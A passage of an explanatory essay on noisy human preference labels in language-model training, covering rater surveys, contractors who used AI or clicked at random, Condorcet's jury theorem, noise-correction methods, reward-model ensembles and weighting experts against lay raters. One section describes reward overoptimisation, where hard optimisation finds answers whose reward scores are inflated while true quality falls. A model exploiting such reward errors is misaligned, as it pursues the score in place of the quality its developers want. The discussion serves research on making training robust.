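Only 14% of respondents said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 36% called their training ineffective. A fact checker in Florida described instructions that went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. Raters who follow different versions of the instructions can disagree even when they are all careful, and a majority vote would only show which version more of them had read.

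These are workers' own accounts of their jobs. The survey didn't compare anyone's labels with a correct answer, so it can't show how many mistakes the time limits caused.

### Raters who use AI or click at random

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do the work. The report, Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), bases some claims on internal documents and others on anonymous interviews.

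According to one of the documents, some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Another contains instructions for reviewers, who check other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use AI themselves or rely on AI detectors, and must judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work without revealing what made them suspicious. So whoever wrote the instructions expected some contractors to use AI, but Cox gives no figure for how many do.

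The claims that AI use is common come from contractors. One said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, confirmed that it bans language models and removes people who use them, but that doesn't show how common AI use is either.

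A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that the contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating answers too. The contractor was probably right, for reasons Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century.

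Crowd workers began using AI soon after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's, and it flagged 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33–46%) as ChatGPT's, depending on how certain it had to be. The margins of error are wide because the sample is small. Keystroke records supported the estimate, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

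These percentages should not be applied to preference labels. Summarising a medical abstract is laborious and easy to hand over to a chatbot, while choosing between two answers takes a single click. Cheating is also harder to detect in a choice between two answers, because the signs that OpenAI's reviewers look for in written critiques, such as repetitive words and frequent dashes, are absent.

A chatbot's choices aren't random either, so if many raters consult the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging won't remove them. Nobody in these reports measured the effect of bad labels on a trained model. IBTimes Australia notes that 404 Media's findings don't prove that OpenAI's models suffered from "model collapse", the deterioration that can follow from training on AI-generated text.

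### What a majority can repair

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the classic argument for averaging in 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, and that each of n raters independently picks it with probability a. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if a is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If a is below one half, the majority becomes less reliable, and its chance of being right approaches zero.

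With three raters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

| Each rater's accuracy | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

The theorem assumes that each question has a correct answer, that raters make errors independently, and that they do better than chance. Raters can differ in skill, as long as the group is large and its average accuracy stays clearly above one half. But accuracy also varies between questions. Raters who average about 70% accuracy across all pairs may average only 40% on questions about drug interactions, where adding votes makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

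Independence between raters is just as important. If all nine raters copy their choice from the same source, their votes carry no more information than one vote. Real raters fall somewhere between copying and full independence, though in the summarisation project, combining three labels helped about as much as it would have if their errors were independent.

### How random labels shrink the score gap

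When developers pool labels instead of taking a vote, random labels weaken the reward signal but don't reverse it. Suppose that careful raters would prefer answer A 90% of the time, and that a share ε of all labels are coin flips. The share of labels for A is then

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε/2

With ε at 20%, p′ is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.82. The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52.

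| Share of labels that are coin flips | Labels for the better answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 40% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 80% | 58% | 0.32 |

Even if four out of five labels are random, the better answer still gets the higher score. A rater who always picks the answer they think is worse does twice as much damage as one who picks at random. If careful raters choose A 90% of the time and 10% of labels are reversed in this way, A's share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, the same as when 20% of labels are random.

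The smaller gap means that training shifts the policy less toward A. With a KL penalty strength β of 0.5 and a policy that starts out giving each answer half the time, the ideal trained policy gives A 98.8% of the time with clean labels and 95.4% of the time when 20% of the labels are coin flips. Developers could make up for this by lowering β to about 0.35.

Lowering β undoes only part of the damage, because noise shrinks large reward gaps the most. If 20% of labels are coin flips, the gap for an answer that 99% of careful raters prefer falls from 4.60 to 2.11, a loss of more than half. The gap for an answer that 60% prefer shrinks by only a fifth. A dangerous mistake that almost everyone rejects therefore looks less exceptional than it should.

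*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports a similar pattern in trained reward models, which were fairly robust to flipped labels on all the datasets it covers, although the flips changed the models' confidence. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general chatbot answers, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when the researchers flipped 30% of the labels. The models had apparently been overconfident, and the noise lowered their confidence.

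If developers knew the rate of errors, they could reverse the shrinkage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the formula. If a share η of labels point the wrong way and d is the gap learned from the noisy labels, the true gap d* satisfies

exp(d*) = (exp(d) − c) / (1 − c · exp(d)), where c = η / (1 − η)

A coin flip is wrong half the time, so if 20% of labels are coin flips, η = 10%. Substituting this η and the noisy gap of 1.52 into the formula gives the original gap of 2.20.

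Developers don't know η, so Wang and colleagues build the correction into the training loss and tune the assumed error rate. They prove that overestimating this rate does no harm, but the proof assumes that the right answer would win every error-free label, which leaves no room for real disagreement. If the assumed error rate is 40%, their loss pushes the gap up without limit for any answer that wins at least 60% of the labels. In the ibuprofen example, two of three raters chose the reassuring answer, so this correction would treat the third rater's preference for a warning as a mistake and make the reassuring answer look certain to be better.

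### When the order changes

The calculation assumes that random labels are spread evenly across prompts, but they may be concentrated on the hard ones, where a rushed rater is most tempted to guess.

Suppose that half of a set of questions about medicines concern drug interactions, and half concern simple matters such as how to store tablets. Careful raters prefer a detailed answer to a brief one 90% of the time on the interaction questions and 30% of the time on the storage questions. If the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of question, it learns the average, a 60% preference for the detailed answer. Now suppose that raters guess on 60% of the interaction questions because checking the facts takes too long. The preference for the detailed answer falls to 66% on those questions and 48% overall, so the reward model now scores the brief answer higher. If the same number of guesses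 had been spread evenly over all the questions, the overall preference for the detailed answer would have been 57%.

A better reward model would distinguish the two kinds of question and rank responses correctly on both, which is one reason to expect noise to harm larger models less. But every reward model has to generalise from some prompts to others, and the prompts with clean labels influence what it learns the most.

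The order can also change by chance if there is too little data. With 100 labels and a true preference of 60%, the wrong answer comes out ahead about 2% of the time. If half of the labels are coin flips, the expected share falls to 55%, and the wrong answer comes out ahead about 13% of the time. Restoring the original reliability takes about four times as many labels. In general, if a fraction ε of labels are coin flips, the number needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − ε)². If a fraction η of labels are wrong, the factor is roughly 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 when 10% are wrong, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

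### Experiments with flipped labels

If this rule is right, a few wrong labels should do little harm, and the harm should grow quickly as the error rate approaches one half. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found this pattern in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. They had a larger reward model label pairs of answers, treated its labels as correct, and then corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. After training, they used the same reward model to judge how often the trained model beat its starting version.

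When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made the model slightly worse when the labels were completely random.

Gao and colleagues also compared errors that were equally likely on every pair with errors that were more likely when the two answers had similar scores. At the same overall error rate, the two kinds did about equal harm. The worry about hard prompts still applies, because it concerns a different situation. Confusing two answers of similar quality matters little, but in the medicine example the raters guess on questions where one answer is much better and they don't have time to find out which.

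A stronger KL penalty didn't work as a remedy and sometimes made things worse. Removing pairs with similar scores helped when the errors were concentrated on those pairs, even though the best threshold removed over half of the data. It didn't help against purely random flips, because the remaining pairs had the same proportion of flipped labels. This filtering relied on the true scores, which developers don't have, so they should expect a smaller benefit.

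Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with two newer models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-1.7B. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in two public datasets, Anthropic's helpful dialogues and the Reddit summaries. In one set of tests, a reward model chose the best of 20 answers, and in the other, they trained the policy directly with DPO. They measured how often the resulting answer beat one from the model before preference training, with GPT-5 as the judge.

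| Method and model | Data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama | Dialogues | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model, Llama | Summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Reward model, Qwen | Dialogues | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward model, Qwen | Summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| DPO, Llama | Dialogues | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, Llama | Summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
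| DPO, Qwen | Dialogues | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO, Qwen | Summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the reward models' results by 4 points on average, and flipping another 20% lowered them by 10 more. In one case, choosing the answer with the highest reward was worse than not choosing at all. The original labels contained mistakes, so the true error rates are higher than those in the column headings. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% at random would raise the error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 45%.

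Averaged over both datasets and all noise levels, the researchers' corrected version of DPO raised the win rate from ordinary DPO's 71.4% to 85.9% for Llama, and from 65.9% to 79.4% for Qwen. They attribute the improvement to the correction for noise, but IPO (identity preference optimisation), which has no such correction, reached 81.8% for Llama and 72.0% for Qwen. IPO aims for a fixed gap between two answers instead of pushing them ever further apart. Much of the improvement may therefore come from stopping DPO from fitting every label too closely.

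Another experiment with DPO, in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), had a similar result. Preference accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. The accuracy of a DPO variant that treats every label as slightly uncertain fell almost as far, from 63.5% to 55.3%.

Experimenters can control artificial flips, but these are also the easiest errors for averaging to remove. *RLTHF* (2025) offers some evidence about the mistakes already present in human data. It reversed every label that conflicted with its model's predictions, which made up 25% of the labels for Anthropic's dialogues and 20% for the Reddit summaries. DPO then achieved a higher win rate on both datasets than with the original labels. *RLTHF* concludes that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced. However, this method can also reverse sincere minority preferences,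 and an overall win rate can't show whether that happened.

### Noise under hard optimisation

Label noise does more harm the more strongly the policy is optimised for the reward model's score. A reward model trained on noisy labels overrates some answers and underrates others. These errors rarely decide the outcome when the model picks the better of two answers, but when it picks the best of several thousand, the winner is quite likely to be an answer whose score is much too high. Beyond some point, further optimisation keeps raising the reward model's score while the true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

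*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether using several reward models could prevent this. The study again treated a larger reward model as the truth, and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. This is pessimistic, because two raters who disagree on 25% of pairs could each be wrong on only about 15%.

The researchers trained five reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting conditions, and combined their scores in three ways. The first method took the average, and the second took the lowest score. The third subtracted a penalty from the average, equal to a constant λ times the variance of the scores.

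Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 3, while four of them give answer B a 2 and one gives it an 8. B has the higher average, 3.2 against 3, entirely because of one outlier. If only the lowest score counts, A wins, 3 to 2. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for the researchers, the penalty reduces B's score to 0.32 and leaves A's unchanged.

The researchers first used the reward models to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. With 25% of the labels flipped, all three ways of combining the scores did better than a single reward model, by up to about 75%. The plain average still led to overoptimisation, but the more cautious methods didn't. In PPO training, the cautious methods needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

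Averaging reward models is different from averaging raters. All five models had learned from the same flipped labels, so their errors weren't independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires. The cautious methods worked better because they used the disagreement between the models as a warning, while a plain average discards it.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, propose averaging the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. They train the models from the same starting point, with different settings and the data in a different order, and then take the mean of each weight. This produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. They argue that each model memorises wrong labels in its own way, so averaging the weights mostly keeps what the models have in common. They claim that averaging the scores preserves the memorised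 errors.

In a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels, since averaging also helps when the policy writes answers unlike those in the training data. Ramé and colleagues also used an AI model both to label the training data and to judge the results, so human raters might have seen a smaller improvement.

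### Whether to keep the pairs that raters disagree about

Developers sometimes try to reduce noise by training only on pairs that raters agree on. This removes many careless labels, but it also removes the difficult comparisons.

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested the trade-off on pairs from OpenAI's summarisation data that several people had judged. Agreement ranged from unanimous, with all 22 votes on one pair going to the same summary, to an 11–11 split on another. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

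The model trained on the balanced set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summariser, the balanced set again gave the best results, measured by how many words and phrases the summaries shared with a human-written one. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters agree when one summary is obviously bad, so a reward model trained only on such pairs learns superficial signs of quality. Harder pairs help it learn finer distinctions, as long as the labels aren't close to random.

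The researchers also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news article summaries. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the model's ranking matches the experts' and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
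| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The balanced set was best for coherence and relevance, but the high-agreement set was far better for factual consistency, so developers who care mainly about false statements might reasonably prefer it. Chance may also explain much of the differences. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement as the balanced set, yet its correlation with factual consistency was about twice as high. The safest conclusion is that training only on the most disputed pairs is a bad idea. The evidence for mixing in some of them is weaker, since it comes from one task and 2,000 comparisons per model.

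### More labels per pair or more pairs

Someone with money for 3,000 labels can collect one label on each of 3,000 pairs or three labels on each of 1,000. If raters are right 70% of the time, the first option gives 3,000 labels that are 70% accurate, and the second gives 1,000 majority votes that are 78% accurate.

The rule for the number of labels needed implies that each label is worth roughly (1 − 2η)² of a perfect one. A single label is then worth 0.16 and a majority of three 0.32, so the 3,000 single labels add up to about 480 perfect ones and the 1,000 majority votes to about 323. Spreading the labels out is better, and it also covers more prompts. Ouyang and colleagues' decision to label most of InstructGPT's comparisons only once therefore makes sense even apart from the cost.

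Repeated labels become more worthwhile when new pairs are expensive, for instance because a specialist has to write the prompts. At the same accuracy of 70%, the two options are about equally good when preparing a pair costs as much as one label. If developers keep the vote split and give unanimous pairs more weight, repeated labels become worthwhile at about half that cost.

Developers also need more than one label on some pairs to measure how often raters disagree and on which prompts. They need repeated labels in test data too, because a wrong label there can make a good reward model look bad. If raters are wrong more often than right on some questions, neither repeated labels nor more single labels will help.

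*RLTHF* proposes sending people the pairs that are hard for a model to judge and having the model label the rest. However, *RLTHF* also reports that these hard pairs were mixed with pairs that a person had mislabelled, because the two look the same in the model's scores. A second person's label could often distinguish them. If the first label was a slip, a careful second rater will probably choose the other answer, whereas on a hard pair the second label might go either way. So it makes sense to collect repeated labels mainly for pairs where the model and the first rater disagree.

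## How equal votes dilute expert judgement

A careful rater who doesn't know the subject can still give a label that is little better than chance. In the ibuprofen example, the two raters who chose the reassuring answer may have read both answers closely without knowing that the drugs interact. Careless mistakes can occur on any prompt, but a gap in knowledge affects the same kinds of prompt repeatedly, and often most people share it. If every label counts equally, the few raters who know the subject have little influence.

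### One pharmacist and four others

Suppose five people compare answers to questions about drug interactions. One is a pharmacist who picks the better answer 90% of the time. The other four have no medical training and each pick it 55% of the time. All five make their mistakes independently.

A majority needs three votes. When the pharmacist is right, at least two of the others must also be right, which happens 75.9% of the time. When the pharmacist is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which happens 39.1% of the time. The majority's accuracy is therefore

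0.9 × 0.759 + 0.1 × 0.391 = 0.72

Taking a vote raises the error rate from the pharmacist's 10% to 28%. Condorcet's jury theorem still holds, since every rater does better than chance, but it guarantees improvement only as the group grows. A majority vote would need about 160 untrained raters to be as reliable as the one pharmacist.

Pooling has a similar effect. The share of labels for the better answer is the average of the five accuracies, (0.9 + 4 × 0.55) / 5 = 0.62, so the reward gap is ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. The pharmacist's labels alone would give a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With β at 0.5 and an even starting split, as in the earlier example, the ideal trained policy gives the better answer 73% of the time with pooled labels and 98.8% with the pharmacist's alone. Lowering β to about 0.11 would restore the 98.8%, but it would also magnify the effect of every other reward gap, including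 those that arose by chance.

Now suppose the four untrained raters share a misconception, for example that any medicine sold without a prescription is safe to combine with others, and so pick the better answer only 40% of the time. The majority is then right 49% of the time. The share of labels for the better answer is (0.9 + 4 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.5, so the reward gap is exactly zero, and no value of β can magnify it. The pharmacist's labels are in the training data, but the other raters' labels cancel them out, so the reward model learns nothing from them about which answer is better.

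One expert offers even less protection in a larger pool. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes equally with N other raters, the reward gap between the better and worse answers falls to zero when the others' accuracy is 0.5 − 0.4/N. That threshold is 40% for four other raters, 46% for ten and 49.6% for a hundred. Below it, the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

### The best weights for known accuracies

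If the developer knows how accurate each rater is, there is a better rule than counting heads. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone votes. A rater with accuracy a votes for A with probability a if A is better, and with probability 1 − a if B is better. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by a / (1 − a), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. When raters err independently, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

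ln(odds that A is better) = Σ w (votes for A) − Σ w (votes for B), where w = ln(a / (1 − a))

The answer with the larger total is always the one more likely to be better, so no other way of combining these votes can be right more often.

The pharmacist's weight is ln 9 = 2.20, and each untrained rater's is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. The four untrained raters have a combined weight of 0.80, so the pharmacist's vote should decide the verdict. Ten such raters who all disagreed with the pharmacist couldn't change it, but eleven could. If the untrained raters are right 40% of the time, each has a weight of −0.41, so a vote from one of them for an answer counts slightly against it. Even then, four of them can't outweigh the pharmacist.

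These weights are closely related to the choice sharpness s that Liu and colleagues review. If a rater picks the better answer with probability σ(s·d), where d is the true gap between the answers, the log odds of being right are s·d. The ideal weights on a given pair are therefore proportional to s, and the pharmacist's s is about eleven times that of the others.

How much weighting helps depends heavily on how accurate the other raters are. In the table, the pharmacist's accuracy stays at 90% while the accuracy of the other four raters varies.

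| Accuracy of the other four | Majority, equal votes | Majority, best weights | Pooled score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 90% | 0 |
| 55% | 72% | 90% | 0.49 |
| 70% | 89% | 92% | 1.05 |
| 83% | 97% | 97% | 1.69 |

An equal vote beats the pharmacist alone once the other raters are right more than about 71% of the time. From 75% upwards, the best weights always give the same verdict as an equal vote, because any three of the four others can then outweigh the pharmacist and the remaining rater. The agreement rates in OpenAI's early summarisation project implied an accuracy of about 83%, if all the disagreement was error. At that accuracy, adding ordinary raters to an expert would help a great deal. Equal votes do serious damage only when most raters are close to guessing or worse, so the harm depends on how often that happens when people judge language model output.

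### How far experts and other raters differ

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups label the same 209 pairs of answers from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese language model. The prompts included general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. One group was made up of highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and the other was hired from the general public. Each group could prefer either answer or call them equal.

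The two groups rarely contradicted each other outright. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. In the remaining quarter, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie. When the researchers counted only pairs with a winner, agreement rose to 77% and opposite verdicts to 6.5%.

Yan and colleagues call the trained group "domain experts", but their appendix describes people trained in annotation, which is different from knowing medicine or law. They didn't compare either group's answers with correct ones, but they had GPT-4 judge 85 examples, chosen mainly because the groups had disagreed on them. GPT-4's judgements matched the trained group's on 64% of these and the public group's on 44%. The trained group may have been more accurate, or its training may have taught it to use the same criteria as GPT-4.

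In MultiPref, one of the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues studied split votes, two of the four raters on each pair were regular crowd workers and the other two had a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank*. But *ResponseRank* draws one of the four labels at random for training and uses the majority vote for testing, so neither step takes the degree into account. If both experts prefer A and both workers prefer B, the vote is a tie, even though A would be the better answer 98% of the time with the accuracies from the pharmacist example.

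Experts and other readers differ much more over fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate the style of 50 well-known authors in up to 450 words. They gave the same task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Readers then made 10,920 judgements comparing a human text with an AI text, without knowing which was which. The readers were 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific.

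The researchers also tested a version of ChatGPT that they had fine-tuned on each author's complete works. They report the results as odds ratios, which look more extreme than the underlying percentages. For example, an odds ratio of 1.87 corresponds to a 58% chance of choosing the AI text. The table converts the odds ratios for writing quality to percentages in the same way.

| AI text | Readers | Chose the AI text | Agreement (κ) |
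|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained writers | about 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General readers | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 70% | 0.12 |

On prompted text, trained writers preferred the human text and general readers preferred the AI text. If a developer pooled the labels of one trained writer and four general readers, about 51% of the labels would favor the AI text. A reward model fitted to the trained writers' labels alone would score the human text about 1.0 higher, while one fitted to the pooled labels would score the AI text very slightly higher.

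General readers hardly agreed with one another about individual pairs, but they leaned slightly towards the AI text overall, and even a slight lean shows up in an average of thousands of judgements. The trained writers disliked clichés and other signs of AI prose. The more confidently a detection program identified a prompted text as AI-written, the less often the trained writers chose it, while general readers were much less sensitive to those signs.

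*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons 28 expert and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. The experts preferred the human text over prompted AI in 82.7% of cases, and wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The lay judges preferred the AI text and mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a text was "easier to follow". The design closely resembles that of the 2025 study and the writers are probably the same people, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

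Earlier studies point the same way but are harder to compare. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two studies in which average readers preferred AI writing to human writing, and two in which literary experts preferred the human writing. But both expert panels compared AI with professional writers, while one of the lay panels compared it with average writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by having both groups judge the same pairs.

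In one medical comparison, evaluators with different levels of expertise had almost the same preferences. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. The beginner preferred the physicians' answer in 69 cases, the advanced evaluator in 68 and the expert in all 70, so merging votes like these would lose nothing.

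The evaluators agreed much less about factual errors. The expert found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced evaluator in 23. For the physicians' answers, the expert's count was 12, and the other two counted 4 and 5. The physicians' answers were apparently so much better overall that every evaluator noticed, whether or not they could identify what was wrong with ChatGPT's. Preference training often compares two answers from the same model. Such an obvious difference is less likely there, and the choice may well depend on an error that only the expert would catch.

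### Rating outside one's field

A developer can limit the problem by letting raters skip questions they don't understand. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had withdrawn this option from some contractors who rated answers from its chatbot, Gemini. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company.

According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters under the old guidelines were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were instead to judge the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip prompts that were missing much of the information or contained harmful material requiring a special consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini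 terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background who could no longer skip a specialised cardiology question. Both articles rely on TechCrunch's report, so neither independently confirms it.

One contractor objected, "I thought the point of skipping was to increase accuracy". The pharmacist example supports this objection if the developer pools the labels. A label with error rate η is worth roughly (1 − 2η)² of a perfect one, so the pharmacist's label is worth 0.64 and each untrained rater's is worth 0.01. A developer who knows who gave which label can weight them accordingly and get 0.68 from all five. Without that knowledge, the developer has five labels with an average accuracy of 62%, worth 5 × 0.24² = 0.29 in total, which is less than half the value of the pharmacist's label alone.

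Google replied that raters provide useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but together help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters judge only what they understand.

This is a reasonable defence if Google keeps judgements of format separate from those of accuracy, or uses the raters' notes to give less weight to labels outside a rater's field. The articles don't describe how Google combines the ratings. A rater who understands only the layout but has to choose one answer overall will choose by layout. If Google uses the ratings only to measure quality, as its statement suggests, the episode concerns evaluation more than the training of a reward model, but poor ratings could still mislead Google about which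 version of Gemini is better.

### Choosing which rater to ask

A developer who knows what each rater is good at can send each comparison to a rater suited to judge it. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets the choice sharpness s of each rater (a "teacher" in this literature) vary from one comparison to the next. The learning algorithm isn't given these values, and the expertise problem is to choose teachers and questions well without them.

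The researchers tested how much the choice of teacher matters in two simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four artificial teachers, each with a different speciality, compared short stretches of behaviour. One version of training picked a teacher at random for each comparison, which corresponds to ordinary pooling. The other always asked the teacher with the highest s for that comparison. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

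| Choice of teacher | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The difference in walking is far too large to be due to chance. The pole-balancing results vary too much between runs for five runs to show whether there is a real difference in that task.

Expert teachers weren't enough, because some comparisons fell outside everyone's speciality, so the researchers also tried choosing pairs of similar behaviours, which are more likely to fall within one teacher's field. This raised the walking reward from 890 to 950 but lowered the pole-balancing reward from 756 to 580, possibly because comparing near-identical behaviours gives the algorithm little information. Combining similarity with a preference for pairs on which the reward models' predictions differed gave 939 for walking and 794 for pole-balancing.

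These experiments show that treating unequal teachers as equal can make a trained policy worse, at least in simulation. The studies of annotators, writers and clinicians are about language models, but they show only that people's labels differ. None of them trained one policy on expert labels and another on lay labels, so the effect on a chatbot is inferred from how reward models learn. Daniels-Koch and Freedman also let their algorithm look up the most expert teacher for every comparison, which no developer can do. They leave the separate problem of estimating expertise from the labels themselves to later work.

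*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also considers what a program gives up by asking for feedback. In its main example, a program recommends conferences to a student. Each day it can either make a recommendation or ask one of three professors which of two types of research paper is more relevant. The program tracks how likely each possible set of relevance scores is and plans ahead to decide whether another answer is worth giving up that day's recommendation.

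The researchers ran 20 versions of this task, 25 times each. The program earned more when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. With random professors, it recommended all three conferences about equally often and typically failed to find the best one. But the choice of professor matters unusually much in this example because the three had a sharpness of 0, 0.01 and 50, so two of them did little more than guess. Real raters probably differ less, in which case random assignment would do less harm.

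The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a perfect teacher always picks the better answer, however small the difference, so the labels don't show how much better it is. A less reliable teacher makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so the share of mistakes shows how large the difference is.

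A reward model needs the size of the gap between two answers as well as its direction. Suppose the pharmacist always prefers an answer with a vital warning and always prefers one that corrects a trivial detail. These choices don't show which gap is larger. A less certain rater with s = 1 might pick the answer with the warning 95% of the time and the one with the correction 55% of the time, and the formula d = ln(p / (1 − p)) / s then gives gaps of 2.94 and 0.20. Barnett and colleagues found that choosing the teacher expected to improve the reward estimate most worked better than always asking the most reliable one.

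This doesn't improve ordinary pooling, because the method requires the developer to know each teacher's s, which pooling ignores. It also assumes that all teachers value the same things and that s is never negative, meaning that even the worst teacher is right at least half the time. In the pharmacist example, this last condition holds for the raters at 55% but not for those at 40%. The latter's mistakes reflect how common the misconception is, so it is wrong to model them as random noise.

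### When an expert shouldn't decide alone

The pharmacist's 90% is an assumption, and experts often agree too little to justify it. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers judging the quality of prompted text had a κ of 0.41. If chance agreement was one half, they agreed on about 70% of pairs. Assuming that one text in each pair is better and that the writers' errors were independent, each writer was right about 82% of the time. Adding the votes of four raters who are each 70% accurate would improve on such an expert's judgement, since an equal vote of all five would be right 87% of the time.

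How much experts agree also depends on what they judge. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate emotional-support replies from language models on three qualities. Their agreement, measured by a weighted κ, was 0.80 for how well a reply soothed the user and 0.69 for how well it reframed the problem. It was only 0.40 for how far the reply endorsed what the user had said, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Lay raters agreed less on all three qualities, with values between 0.08 and 0.27 on a similar scale. Even so, a single expert's rating of endorsement would be a weak basis for training.

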